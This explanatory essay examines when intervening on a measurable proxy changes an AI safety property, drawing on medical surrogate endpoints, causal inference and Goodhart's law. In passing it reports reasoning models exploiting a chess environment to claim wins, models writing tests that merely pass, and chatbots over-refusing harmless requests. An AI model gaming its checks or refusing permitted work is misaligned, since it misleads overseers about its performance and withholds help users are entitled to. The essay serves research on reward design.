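# When intervening on a correlate of a safety property works and when it backfires

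## What does it mean to intervene on a correlate of a safety property?

AI developers want language models to have certain safety properties, such as being honest or refusing to help someone build a weapon. Most such properties are hard to measure and harder to change directly, so developers often work on a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to go along with the property they care about, which is called the target. A lever is an action developers take to change the proxy in the hope that the target will change too. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what happens when someone changes a variable, helps them judge when that hope is reasonable.

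### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with many skipped beats (beats out of step with the regular rhythm) had an unusually high risk of sudden death. They also had drugs that stopped the skipped beats. As Mike Lauer, a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health, recalled in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), doctors inferred that the drugs should prevent sudden death and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. Many thought the drugs so obviously worked that a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical.

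A few sceptics got their trial anyway. The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six skipped beats an hour and few or no symptoms, and first tried the drugs on each patient. They randomized only those whose skipped beats a drug had suppressed, 1,727 of 2,309 by the time of the *Preliminary report* (1989). Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The relative risk was 3.6 for deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarized, there were 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

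Failure to suppress the beats can't explain this result, because every patient in the comparison had already responded to the drugs during screening. Patients whose beats were easy to suppress had about two-fifths less risk of arrhythmic death than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who compared responders with non-responders, without a placebo group, would therefore have seen the responders live longer and credited the drug.

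Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The trial shows that we can't conclude an intervention will improve the target just because it improves a proxy that predicts the target. Proxies can still be useful, and NIH points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also lower the risk of stroke, heart attack or early death. The trial also doesn't show that the same drugs are harmful for every patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current role, argues that doctors extended the finding from heart attack survivors to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

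### Observing a variable and setting it

The inference fails because it confuses two quantities. P(target | proxy = p) is the probability of the target among cases where the proxy happens to equal p. P(target | do(proxy = p)) is the probability of the target if someone forced the proxy to equal p in every case. Anyone with enough records can estimate the first, but those records may not describe what would happen if the proxy were forced.

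Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer*, illustrate the difference between filtering and intervening with ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise and fall together because they share a cause, hot weather. Filtering for days with high sales picks out hot days, which have more crime. Closing every ice cream shop stops sales from depending on temperature and doesn't change the amount of crime.

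Suppose half of all days are hot, violent crime is high on 60 percent of hot days and 20 percent of cold ones, and ice cream sales are high on 90 percent of hot days and 10 percent of cold ones. Among high-sales days, nine in ten are hot, so the chance of high crime is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. Among low-sales days it is 0.24. A forecaster could make good use of this strong correlation. But if the city forces sales up every day, or down every day, half the days are still hot, and the chance of high crime is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 in both cases.

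In general, with x for the proxy, y for the target and z for the shared cause:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The two lines differ only in the last factor. Observing x gives information about z, so the first line weights each value of z by how often it occurs alongside x. Setting x doesn't change z, so the second line uses the ordinary frequency of z. Statisticians call the second line the adjustment formula, and it holds when z includes all the direct causes of x. Using it in practice requires knowing and measuring those causes.

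No amount of data on x and y alone can supply that knowledge. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example that we cannot tell from how often a symptom and a disease occur together whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Pearl defines the do operation on a model of how the world produces the data. The operation replaces the equation that determines x with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. A randomized experiment does this physically, because a coin flip replaces whatever would otherwise have decided who gets the treatment.

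The arrhythmia investigators could randomize a drug but not skipped beats, so they estimated P(death | do(drug)), which need not equal P(death | do(no skipped beats)). The notation do(proxy = p) describes an ideal intervention that sets the proxy and affects the target only through it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell note this assumption and add that the model has to include any side effects explicitly. The heart drugs had side effects, although the investigators could not identify the mechanism behind the extra deaths. Interventions on AI systems can also have side effects. When an intervention changes a behaviour that it was not meant to change, that change is an off-target effect.

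### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Developers produce a usable model in stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes in detail.

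In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's weights to make it better at predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, whether or not the continuation answers a question. When Lambert prompts a base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gives the right name and then continues with executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The first round usually uses questions paired with good answers, and the model is still trained to predict the next token.

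In reinforcement learning, the developer scores whatever the system does instead of providing an example answer. Lambert explains this with a thermostat that gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, the learning procedure makes the choices that earned points more likely, until the thermostat heats the room when it is cold. With a language model, the action is typically a whole response, and the score comes at the end.

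For most of what people want from a chatbot, nobody can write down a scoring rule, so developers train a second network to produce the score. This is the reward model. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores r reproduce their choices:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted chance is one half if A and B score equally and about 88 percent if A scores two points higher.

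Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. To stop it from wandering too far, developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the one they started from. The quantity that training maximizes is

average reward − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), is zero when two distributions match. In this direction it grows large when the new model often produces text that the reference model would almost never have produced. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The penalty registers only distance, though, so a short move in a bad direction costs no more than an equally short move in a good one.

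### Activations, directions and probes

All of these stages change the weights. Researchers can also intervene on the network while it runs. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, typically thousands of them. These numbers are the activations, and each list, written h, is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers associate with a concept or behaviour.

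The simplest way to find one is a difference of means. To get a direction for refusal, a researcher might collect a few hundred harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse, and a few hundred harmless ones, which it tends to answer. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer and one token position, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h on harmful requests) − mean(h on harmless requests)

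If activations had only two dimensions and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be v = (2, 0). Steering then means changing the activations along v while the model is generating text:

h ← h + αv

With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which is closer to the harmful-request average. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction. Researchers can also remove the direction by subtracting h's component along it, which in this toy case sets the first coordinate to zero.

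A probe uses the same activations without changing them. It is a small classifier, often just σ(w · h + b), that researchers train on labelled examples to output the probability that a concept is present, for example that a statement is false or a request is harmful. A reward model has a similar structure, since developers commonly build one by attaching a small scoring layer to the last activations of a language model. The main difference is that they usually train the language model as well.

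A probe estimates P(concept | h), which is observational. So is the difference of means, v. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as in whether the model refuses them, and v mixes all of these differences together. A researcher who then steers the model by adding αv to its activations moves from observation to intervention, as the cardiologists did when they went from counting skipped beats to suppressing them.

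### Three families of lever

Steering is one family of such interventions. For example, a developer who wants a model to withhold help with serious harm might add the refusal direction to the model's activations. The proxy is how far the activations lie along that direction, and the target is that people with dangerous plans get no useful help.

Data curation means choosing what the model learns from by removing, adding or reweighting training text. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that does not abuse its users, and runs a classifier over the pretraining text to discard abusive documents. The proxy is the share of training text that the classifier flags as abusive. The target is how the finished model treats people, possibly in conversations unlike anything in the discarded documents.

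Reward shaping means choosing or adjusting the score in reinforcement learning. A developer who wants honesty could ask annotators which of two answers seems more truthful, train a reward model on their choices, and reward answers that it scores highly. The score is the proxy and honesty is the target. They differ wherever an annotator believes something false, because the annotator tends to choose the answer that matches that belief.

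### Why developers use proxies at all

Medicine uses surrogate measures because, according to NIH, trials that use them are "easier, faster, and cheaper". In the arrhythmia trial, the early comparison took 1,455 patients and ten months to record 78 deaths, whereas a portable heart monitor can count skipped beats in a day.

AI developers face the same economics, along with some extra difficulties. Serious failures may be too rare to show up in testing. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it about 99 times in 100. Some failures are too dangerous to provoke for real, and others would occur only in situations that have not arisen yet. Honesty is also hard to test because, on the questions where it matters most, the developer may not know the right answer and so cannot check the model's.

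Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of many thousands of responses, and no one can check whether each one did any good in the world. A reward model supplies the scores instead. Lambert writes that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the model being trained serves its users.

### Three senses in which a lever can work

When someone reports that an intervention works, they may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the intervention, with everything else equal, moved the proxy in the intended direction. For example, skipped heartbeats disappeared, activations shifted along the refusal direction, or the reward went up. This is the easiest result to obtain because the proxy is by definition something the developer can measure.

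A stronger claim is that the safety property moved with the proxy. Testing that requires measuring the safety property separately, with and without the intervention, and the arrhythmia drugs failed this test. Chatbots have had a milder version of the problem. In 2023 several models declined innocent requests because of a single alarming word, and Lambert reproduces one model's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Counting refusals would have made that model look safer, even though stopping a stuck program harms no one. Whether changing a proxy also changes the safety property depends on how the two are causally connected, which correlation alone does not establish.

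The most demanding claim is that the link between the proxy and the safety property survives further optimization. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours high values of the proxy. Developers raise it when they steer with a larger α, filter data more strictly, train for longer against a reward model, lower β, or keep the best-scoring of many candidate models. A good proxy may work only within a limited range. For example, lowering high blood pressure protects a patient, but lowering it too far makes the patient faint. AI adds a further danger because a model in training can find its own ways to raise the score. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it. A test at one level of optimization pressure therefore covers only that level, and developers seldom keep the setting they first tried.

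## When does changing a proxy change the property it stands for?

Whether changing a proxy changes the target depends on why the two are correlated. Statisticians draw the possible reasons as causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A while holding everything else fixed could change B. The same correlation can fit several diagrams, and changing the proxy has different effects in each.

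### Where the proxy sits

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. The contributions are the proxy and engineering skill is the target. Contributing may make people more skilled (contributions → skill), or skilled people may be more likely to contribute (skill → contributions). The company would see a correlation either way. But applicants who contribute more in response to the screening become more skilled only if contributing causes skill.

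When the proxy causes the target, raising the proxy changes the target, although not necessarily by the amount the correlation suggests. When the proxy is an effect of the target, changing the proxy does nothing to the target. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab may be an example. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug because it reduced visible plaque in the brain. Later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz) raises one possible explanation, that the plaque is just a symptom of the disease.

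The proxy and the target can also share a cause without either affecting the other, like ice cream sales and crime. Forcing the proxy to change then leaves the target alone, but changing the shared cause changes both. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from AI. Programs with many unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of the code) tend to be correct, because careful development produces both the tests and the correct code. A language model told to add unit tests can write tests that pass without doing any of the careful work. A failing test can lead someone to fix a bug, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it concludes that tests are a symptom of good code and not a cause of it. But a test that a model wrote just so it would pass won't lead to such a fix.

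Finally, the proxy can be a mediator, which lies on the path from the lever to the target (lever → proxy → target). Any proxy that causes the target becomes a mediator once someone finds a lever that moves it. The trouble is that real levers often do other things too. Suppose the lever raises the proxy by a, each unit of the proxy raises the target by b, and the lever also changes the target by d through routes that bypass the proxy. If the effects are linear, then

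total effect on the target = ab + d

A developer could know a and b exactly and still get the sign wrong if d is negative and larger in magnitude than ab. A side path can also help. Hsiao and colleagues contrast aducanumab with Jardiance, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. Approving the drug based on the surrogate was the right decision, but we can't tell from this result alone how much of the benefit came from lower glucose and how much from the drug's other effects.

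### A worked example

Let U, e1 and e2 be independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

P = U + e1

G = U + e2

P is the proxy, G is the target and U is their shared cause. For instance, P could be the number of sources a chatbot cites in an answer, G the answer's accuracy, and U how well the training text covered the subject, each on a scale where 0 is average.

P and G each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5 and the best prediction of G from P is P/2. Half of the variation in P comes from U, which also affects G, and half comes from e1, which doesn't. If we observe an answer with P = 2, we should predict G = 1. But if someone sets P to 2, U and e2 don't change, so the mean of G stays at 0. Raising U by 2 raises both P and G by 2, which is twice the gain in G that the correlation predicts, because none of the increase in P comes from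 e1.

Now add a lever T that raises the proxy and harms the target:

P = U + e1 + T

G = U + e2 − 0.5T

T might be an instruction to cite more sources, which also leads the chatbot to make up claims to go with them. At T = 2, the mean of P rises to 2. Based on the correlation, we would expect G to rise by 1, but it falls by 1.

| What someone does | Mean of P | Mean of G |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out cases where P = 2 | 2 | 1 |
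| Sets P to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Raises U by 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Applies T = 2 | 2 | −1 |

The proxy has the same mean in every row, and a developer couldn't detect the harm from the correlation between P and G either once the lever is in use. Among answers with T = 2, that correlation is still 0.5. If the developer applies T = 2 to a random half of the answers and pools all the records, it falls only to about 0.19. Answers with more citations would still be more accurate on average, even though the instruction to cite more had made the chatbot worse.

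### What makes a valid surrogate?

Medical statisticians have tried for decades to specify when a trial can rely on a surrogate. The best-known attempt is from 1989, when Prentice defined a surrogate, in effect, as a measure for which a test of "the treatment does nothing to the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment does nothing to the true endpoint". *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, calls this the first formal statistical approach. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list four criteria:

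- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the final outcome.
- The surrogate affects the final outcome.
- The treatment's effect on the final outcome runs entirely through the surrogate.

To check whether a treatment's effect runs entirely through the surrogate, statisticians predict the outcome from the treatment and the surrogate together. If the surrogate carries the whole effect, knowing who got the treatment should not improve the prediction, and the coefficient on treatment should be zero. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that this test doesn't justify a causal conclusion, because some other variable may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Randomizing the treatment doesn't solve this, since the surrogate comes after the treatment and is not itself randomized.

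As a result, the regression can reject a proxy that carries the whole effect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a simple example, which in the notation above is P = T + U and G = P + U. The treatment affects G only through P, but the best prediction of G from P and T is 2P − T, so the coefficient on treatment is −1. The coefficient is negative because, when a treated case and an untreated case have the same P, the treated case has a lower U and therefore a lower G.

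The regression can also accept a proxy that has no effect on the target. Suppose the proxy is P = T + U and the target is G = T + U + e, where T is the treatment, U is another cause of both, and e is independent noise. Once P is known, T doesn't improve the prediction of G, so the coefficient on treatment is zero. The treatment moves both P and G, and P predicts G, so the data appear to satisfy all four criteria. But P does not appear in the equation for G, so the proxy is reliable for judging T but not for judging an intervention that changes P alone, which would leave G the same. AI developers face this risk whenever they validate a proxy using one training method and then use it to judge another.

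*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls Prentice's criteria still conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". One practical difficulty is that a side path can make an estimate badly wrong without being detected. Chen studied online experiments in which a company predicts a slow outcome, such as a purchase, from early signals, such as a website visit. A common method, the surrogate index, assumes that the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome once the early signals are known. In data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index's estimate of the treatment effect was off by 24.9 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7.2 percent of the time. A diagnostic test detected the problem in only 11 percent of the random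 splits of the data that Chen tried. The test did detect the problem in a second experiment, which had about 14 million users. A small AI safety evaluation that finds no sign of a side path is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Three sources of the surrogate paradox

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways in which the surrogate paradox can arise. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues summarize them.

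**A direct effect that bypasses the proxy.** Here the direct effect, d, outweighs the effect through the proxy, ab. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot to check its answers before replying. Checking catches mistakes, but the fine-tuning examples contain outdated facts, which the chatbot also learns. If the checking removes three errors per hundred answers and the outdated facts add five, the chatbot checks more but makes two more errors per hundred answers than before. The arrhythmia drugs may have harmed patients in a similar way, by some route other than skipped beats.

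**Confounding.** A shared cause can hide the fact that the proxy itself does harm, even if the lever has no side path. Let P = U + e1 as before, but now let

G = 2U − 0.5P + e2

In observational data, each extra unit of P still predicts an extra 0.5 of G, as in the worked example. But intervening to add a unit of P lowers G by 0.5. For example, P could be the number of caveats in an answer and G how much a reader learns from it. Careful writers explain things well and also add caveats, so readers tend to learn more from answers with many caveats. A developer who trained a model to add caveats would make its answers harder to follow without improving the explanations.

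**Lack of transitivity.** Even if a lever raises the proxy on average, and the proxy raises the target on average, the lever may not raise the target on average, because the two averages can come from different cases. Suppose a model receives 70 harmless requests and 30 dangerous ones. At first it refuses 10 of the harmless requests and 20 of the dangerous ones. After some safety training, it refuses 50 of the harmless ones, because they contain alarming words, and only 10 of the dangerous ones. Refusals have doubled from 30 to 60. Refusals improve safety on average, since refusing a dangerous request prevents harm and refusing a harmless one doesn't make it more dangerous. But the training has made the model less safe, because it now helps with 20 dangerous requests instead of 10.

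A good average result can also hide harm to individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds how many people a favourable surrogate could mislead in this way.

There are conditions that rule out the average version of the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) takes three of them from earlier work by Parast and colleagues:

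- With or without the lever, cases with a higher proxy tend to have a better target.
- The lever shifts the whole distribution of the proxy upwards, and not only its mean.
- Among cases with the same proxy value, those that got the lever do at least as well as those that didn't.

These are enough because we can split the change from the untreated group to the treated group into two steps, neither of which makes the target worse on average. First we raise the proxy but keep the untreated group's relationship between proxy and target. Then we hold the proxy fixed and switch to the treated group's relationship, which is at least as good at every value of the proxy.

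Therefore, if the lever raises the proxy and the proxy predicts the target in both groups, any paradox must show up when we compare cases with the same proxy value. In the worked example, the expected G at P = p is p/2 without the lever and p/2 − 2 with it. In the refusal example, 10 of the 70 requests that the model answered before the training were dangerous, compared with 20 of 40 afterwards, which the number of refusals alone could not show.

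Hsiao and colleagues point out two limits of such conditions. First, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an intervention can violate them and still do no harm. Second, researchers can check them only in a study that recorded the outcome. To use them in a new study that records only the surrogate, researchers have to assume that the surrogate and the outcome are related exactly as before, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely.

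### Causal Goodhart

AI researchers reached many of the same ideas through Goodhart's law. Scott Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* splits the law into four mechanisms. In one of them, causal Goodhart, the correlation between proxy and goal is not causal, so intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal. Garrabrant's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

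Garrabrant notes that this failure disappears if we select cases with a high proxy value instead of creating them. A developer who tests several finished algorithms and keeps the one with the best score hasn't changed how any of them performs. In the worked example, selecting cases where P = 2 gives an average G of 1. Very strong selection can still go wrong for other reasons. Steering a model's activations or training it on a reward is different because it changes the model.

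When Garrabrant wrote the post, he couldn't think of a good AI example and expected AI systems to avoid the error easily. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* later presented a simple environment in which a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm did make the error. That algorithm was off-policy, meaning that it could learn from experience generated by a different way of behaving. An on-policy algorithm, which learns from the results of its own current behaviour, did not make the error, plausibly because it keeps carrying out the intervention and observing the effects.

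*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides causal Goodhart into three cases by where a "regulator", the person trying to improve the goal, intervenes.

In metric manipulation, the regulator changes the metric's value directly. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades teaches them nothing and makes the grades a less accurate measure of what they know.

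In an intermediary intervention, the regulator sets a variable X through which the goal affects the metric (goal → X → metric). Suppose students who understand a topic show their working, and examiners give marks for it. A teacher who makes everyone memorize a standard layout for the working raises marks without improving understanding, so marks no longer indicate who understands the topic.

In a shared cause intervention, the regulator sets X, which affects both the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which affect scores on two correlated tests. Scores on both tests may rise, but the correlation between them probably falls, because the students now differ less in those skills, which were one cause of the correlation.

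We call this a failure even though acting on the shared cause gave the best result in the worked example. In that example, we raised U by 2 in every case, which preserved the differences between cases and kept the correlation at 0.5. If the regulator instead sets U to 2 in every case, P and G still average 2, but they vary only through e1 and e2, which are unrelated. The target has improved, but the proxy no longer helps us predict it. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly note that the outcome need not be worse than if nobody had intervened, but that selecting or intervening further based on the metric can be counterproductive.

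*On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to machine learning. It shows that a model that learns from causally structured data without taking the structure into account can end up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. The paper distinguishes three structures: ordinary confounding, a new one called "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each includes the true goal, the proxy, the covariates (the inputs from which the model learns) and, where needed, hidden variables. The covariates matter because a developer who trains a model usually doesn't choose which features it will rely on.

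### Gaming and improvement

In many cases, someone announces a score and other people decide how to raise it, so nobody intervenes on the proxy directly. Researchers call the study of this situation strategic classification. Miller and colleagues use causal diagrams to define which responses count as gaming and which count as improvement.

In their model, an agent with features x sees a scoring rule f and picks the change a that maximizes

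f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where c is what the change costs. Researchers then ask what happens to the true quality Y. The improvement that the rule produces is the average of Y after everyone has responded, minus the average before. If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The definition has to be causal, because it depends on what Y would become if the agent changed some features, and not on the usual Y of people who already have those features. Intuition is not always a good guide here. Miller and colleagues mention that rewarding employees for punctuality sounds like a plausible way to make them more productive, but the evidence suggests that it isn't.

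An agent can improve Y only by changing something that causes Y. It might seem to follow that a score encourages improvement only if it measures causes, but Miller and colleagues show that this is wrong. In their counterexample, a causal feature X affects Y, Y affects a sign Z, and the rule scores only Z. We can think of these as study, understanding and a test result. Suppose the student gains one point of benefit for each point on the test, and that changing study by s and the test result by t costs

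s²/2 + t² − st

The last term means that raising both together takes less effort than raising each separately, perhaps because material is easier to remember once the student has studied it. The student's best response is s = 1 and t = 1, so understanding rises by 1 even though the test measures only a sign of it. If we change the last term to + st, so that study competes with cramming for the same hours, the best response is s = −1 and t = 1, so the test result still rises by 1 but understanding falls by 1.

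So the effect of a score depends on which route to a high score is easiest, as well as on the causal diagram. In reinforcement learning, we can loosely treat the model in training as the agent and the reward as its score. The difficulty of a change is then how hard it is for training to find, plus any KL penalty. A reward for seeming honest could produce honesty if being honest is the easiest way to seem honest.

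Miller and colleagues also prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires working out causal directions. Suppose we know that A and B are linked but not which causes the other. We can set up a problem in which agents can change only A, and ask for a rule that makes B go up. Such a rule exists if A causes B (assuming that some change to a cause can always improve its effect), but not if B causes A. Anyone who could always answer this kind of question could therefore find the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram. Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible, but designers have to do causal analysis to create them, whether or not they call it that. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that existing methods in this literature all assume something about the causal structure, and that several work only for regression.

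### Choosing where to intervene

Intervening on a cause of the target property therefore tends to change the target too, while intervening on a downstream sign of it does not. A side path from the intervention can break this rule, either by undoing the benefit of changing a real cause or by making a change to a mere sign look more effective than it should.

Downstream signs are still useful for measurement. Mateusz describes the arrangement we want as intervention → target → measure. A thermometer can show whether a heater works because the room's temperature causes the reading, but holding a match under the thermometer won't warm the room. Similarly, a developer can use a sign of honesty to check the effect of an intervention on honesty. The sign stops being a good check if the intervention also affects it other than through honesty.

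Applying the rule requires knowing which variables are upstream. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends inferring the causal structure with statistical methods and checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy. Manheim is more pessimistic. He argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that people don't get causality right even in much simpler policy systems, and that a small mistake can cause severe harm that is slow to appear. This pessimism seems reasonable for a model with billions of weights.

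A developer can measure the target while the lever is in use, and nothing else can substitute for this if a side path is possible. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a way to handle hidden shared causes of the surrogate and the outcome, but its method still requires the assumption that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. If no dataset records the treatment and the outcome together, the data cannot reveal such an effect. In the worked example, a developer who recorded only the proxy would see the same rise of 2 from raising U by 2 and from applying T = 2, although the target ends up 3 points lower in the second case.

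## Why can a proxy that works at first fail when it is optimized harder?

More optimization pressure can make the target worse even if a developer has measured the target while the lever was in use and found that it improved. This is because stronger pressure selects cases unlike the ones the developer checked.

### Regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart

Besides causal Goodhart, Garrabrant's taxonomy includes three other mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the target plus noise, so anyone who picks high scores partly picks lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a target X and noise Z that are independent and normally distributed:

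E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the target and the noise have equal variance, then on average half of an unusually high score is noise. The target is lower than the score, but a higher score still means a better target on average.

The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this isn't Goodhart's law. Height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, so the tallest player won't be the best one. But seven-foot players are still better on average than players of six foot three, and height is no worse a measure at the top than it was before anyone selected on it. The post proposes reserving the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. The objection seems right, since the formula just describes regression to the mean. Developers still have to allow for that regression, because the score will overstate their gains.

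Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes cases outside the range where the proxy tracked the target. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained only on answers for which longer is better. It learns that longer is always better, so its scores keep rising after extra length has stopped helping.

In adversarial Goodhart, the system under optimization actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but more recent models can. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite experiments in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. The blog post also criticizes the adversarial category as too broad, and Manheim agreed in the comments that it needed more work.

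### Why the tails matter

To study these effects mathematically, researchers write

M = G + ξ

where M is the proxy, G is the target and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They represent optimization by keeping only the cases where M is above a threshold m, and then raising m. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four regimes by what happens as m approaches the highest value M can take. In the table, sup G and inf G are the upper and lower limits of G, which may be infinite.

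| Regime | Correlation of G and M, given M > m | Mean of G, given M > m |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays above 0 beyond some threshold | Approaches sup G |
| Benign | Approaches 0 | Approaches sup G |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level l < sup G beyond some threshold |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches inf G |

The definitions overlap a little. A correlation can stay positive while it shrinks to zero, and every strong case also meets the weak definition.

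The regime depends largely on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal variable has a light tail, so it is over a million times less likely to exceed its mean by six standard deviations than by three. With a heavy tail, such as a power law, doubling the threshold might make exceeding it only eight times less likely. When M is enormous, at least one of G and ξ must be very large, and it is usually the one with the heavier tail.

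If G has a heavy tail and ξ a light one, there is therefore no Goodhart effect. If both are normal and independent, the effect is benign. The mean of G keeps growing in proportion to m, although M becomes less and less informative about which of the remaining cases is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this still holds when G and ξ are correlated, as long as G has the larger variance.

A proxy can fail under stricter selection when the discrepancy ξ has a heavier tail than the target G. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take a G spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add an independent power-law ξ to get the proxy M. As selection gets stricter, the mean of G rises, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, its value without selection. They call this strong Goodhart because G and M become negatively correlated among the top cases. Under the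 2025 definitions it is only weak Goodhart, because G doesn't approach its minimum.

The outcome can be worse if the discrepancy depends on the target G. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large discrepancies tend to occur at low values of G, and strict selection drives G to its minimum. A lighter tail makes G fall faster in this example, so heavier tails aren't always more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the mean of G goes to minus infinity, although the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G.

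### A worked example

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer, M, is the answer's real quality, G, plus an error, ξ. G is standard normal, and ξ is 0 except in one case in a thousand, chosen at random, where a glitch makes it 10. M and G then have a correlation of about 0.95.

| Cases kept, ranked by M | Mean of M | Mean of G | Mean of G without the glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.84 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
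| Top 1% | 3.43 | 2.43 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 10.0 | 0 | 3.37 |
| Top 0.01% | 11.75 | 1.75 | 3.96 |

The glitched cases make up 1 percent of the top 10 percent, 10 percent of the top 1 percent, and practically all of the top 0.1 percent. Their quality is ordinary, so in the top 0.1 percent the mean of G falls to 0 while the mean of M rises to 10. A developer who checked real quality in the top 10 percent and then the top 1 percent would have seen it improve from the first group to the second.

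With even stricter selection, G recovers, because the remaining cases all have the same glitch and differ only in quality. In the limit, this example has no Goodhart effect. The regimes describe what happens under unlimited pressure, so a developer can't use them to predict the effect of the pressure actually in use.

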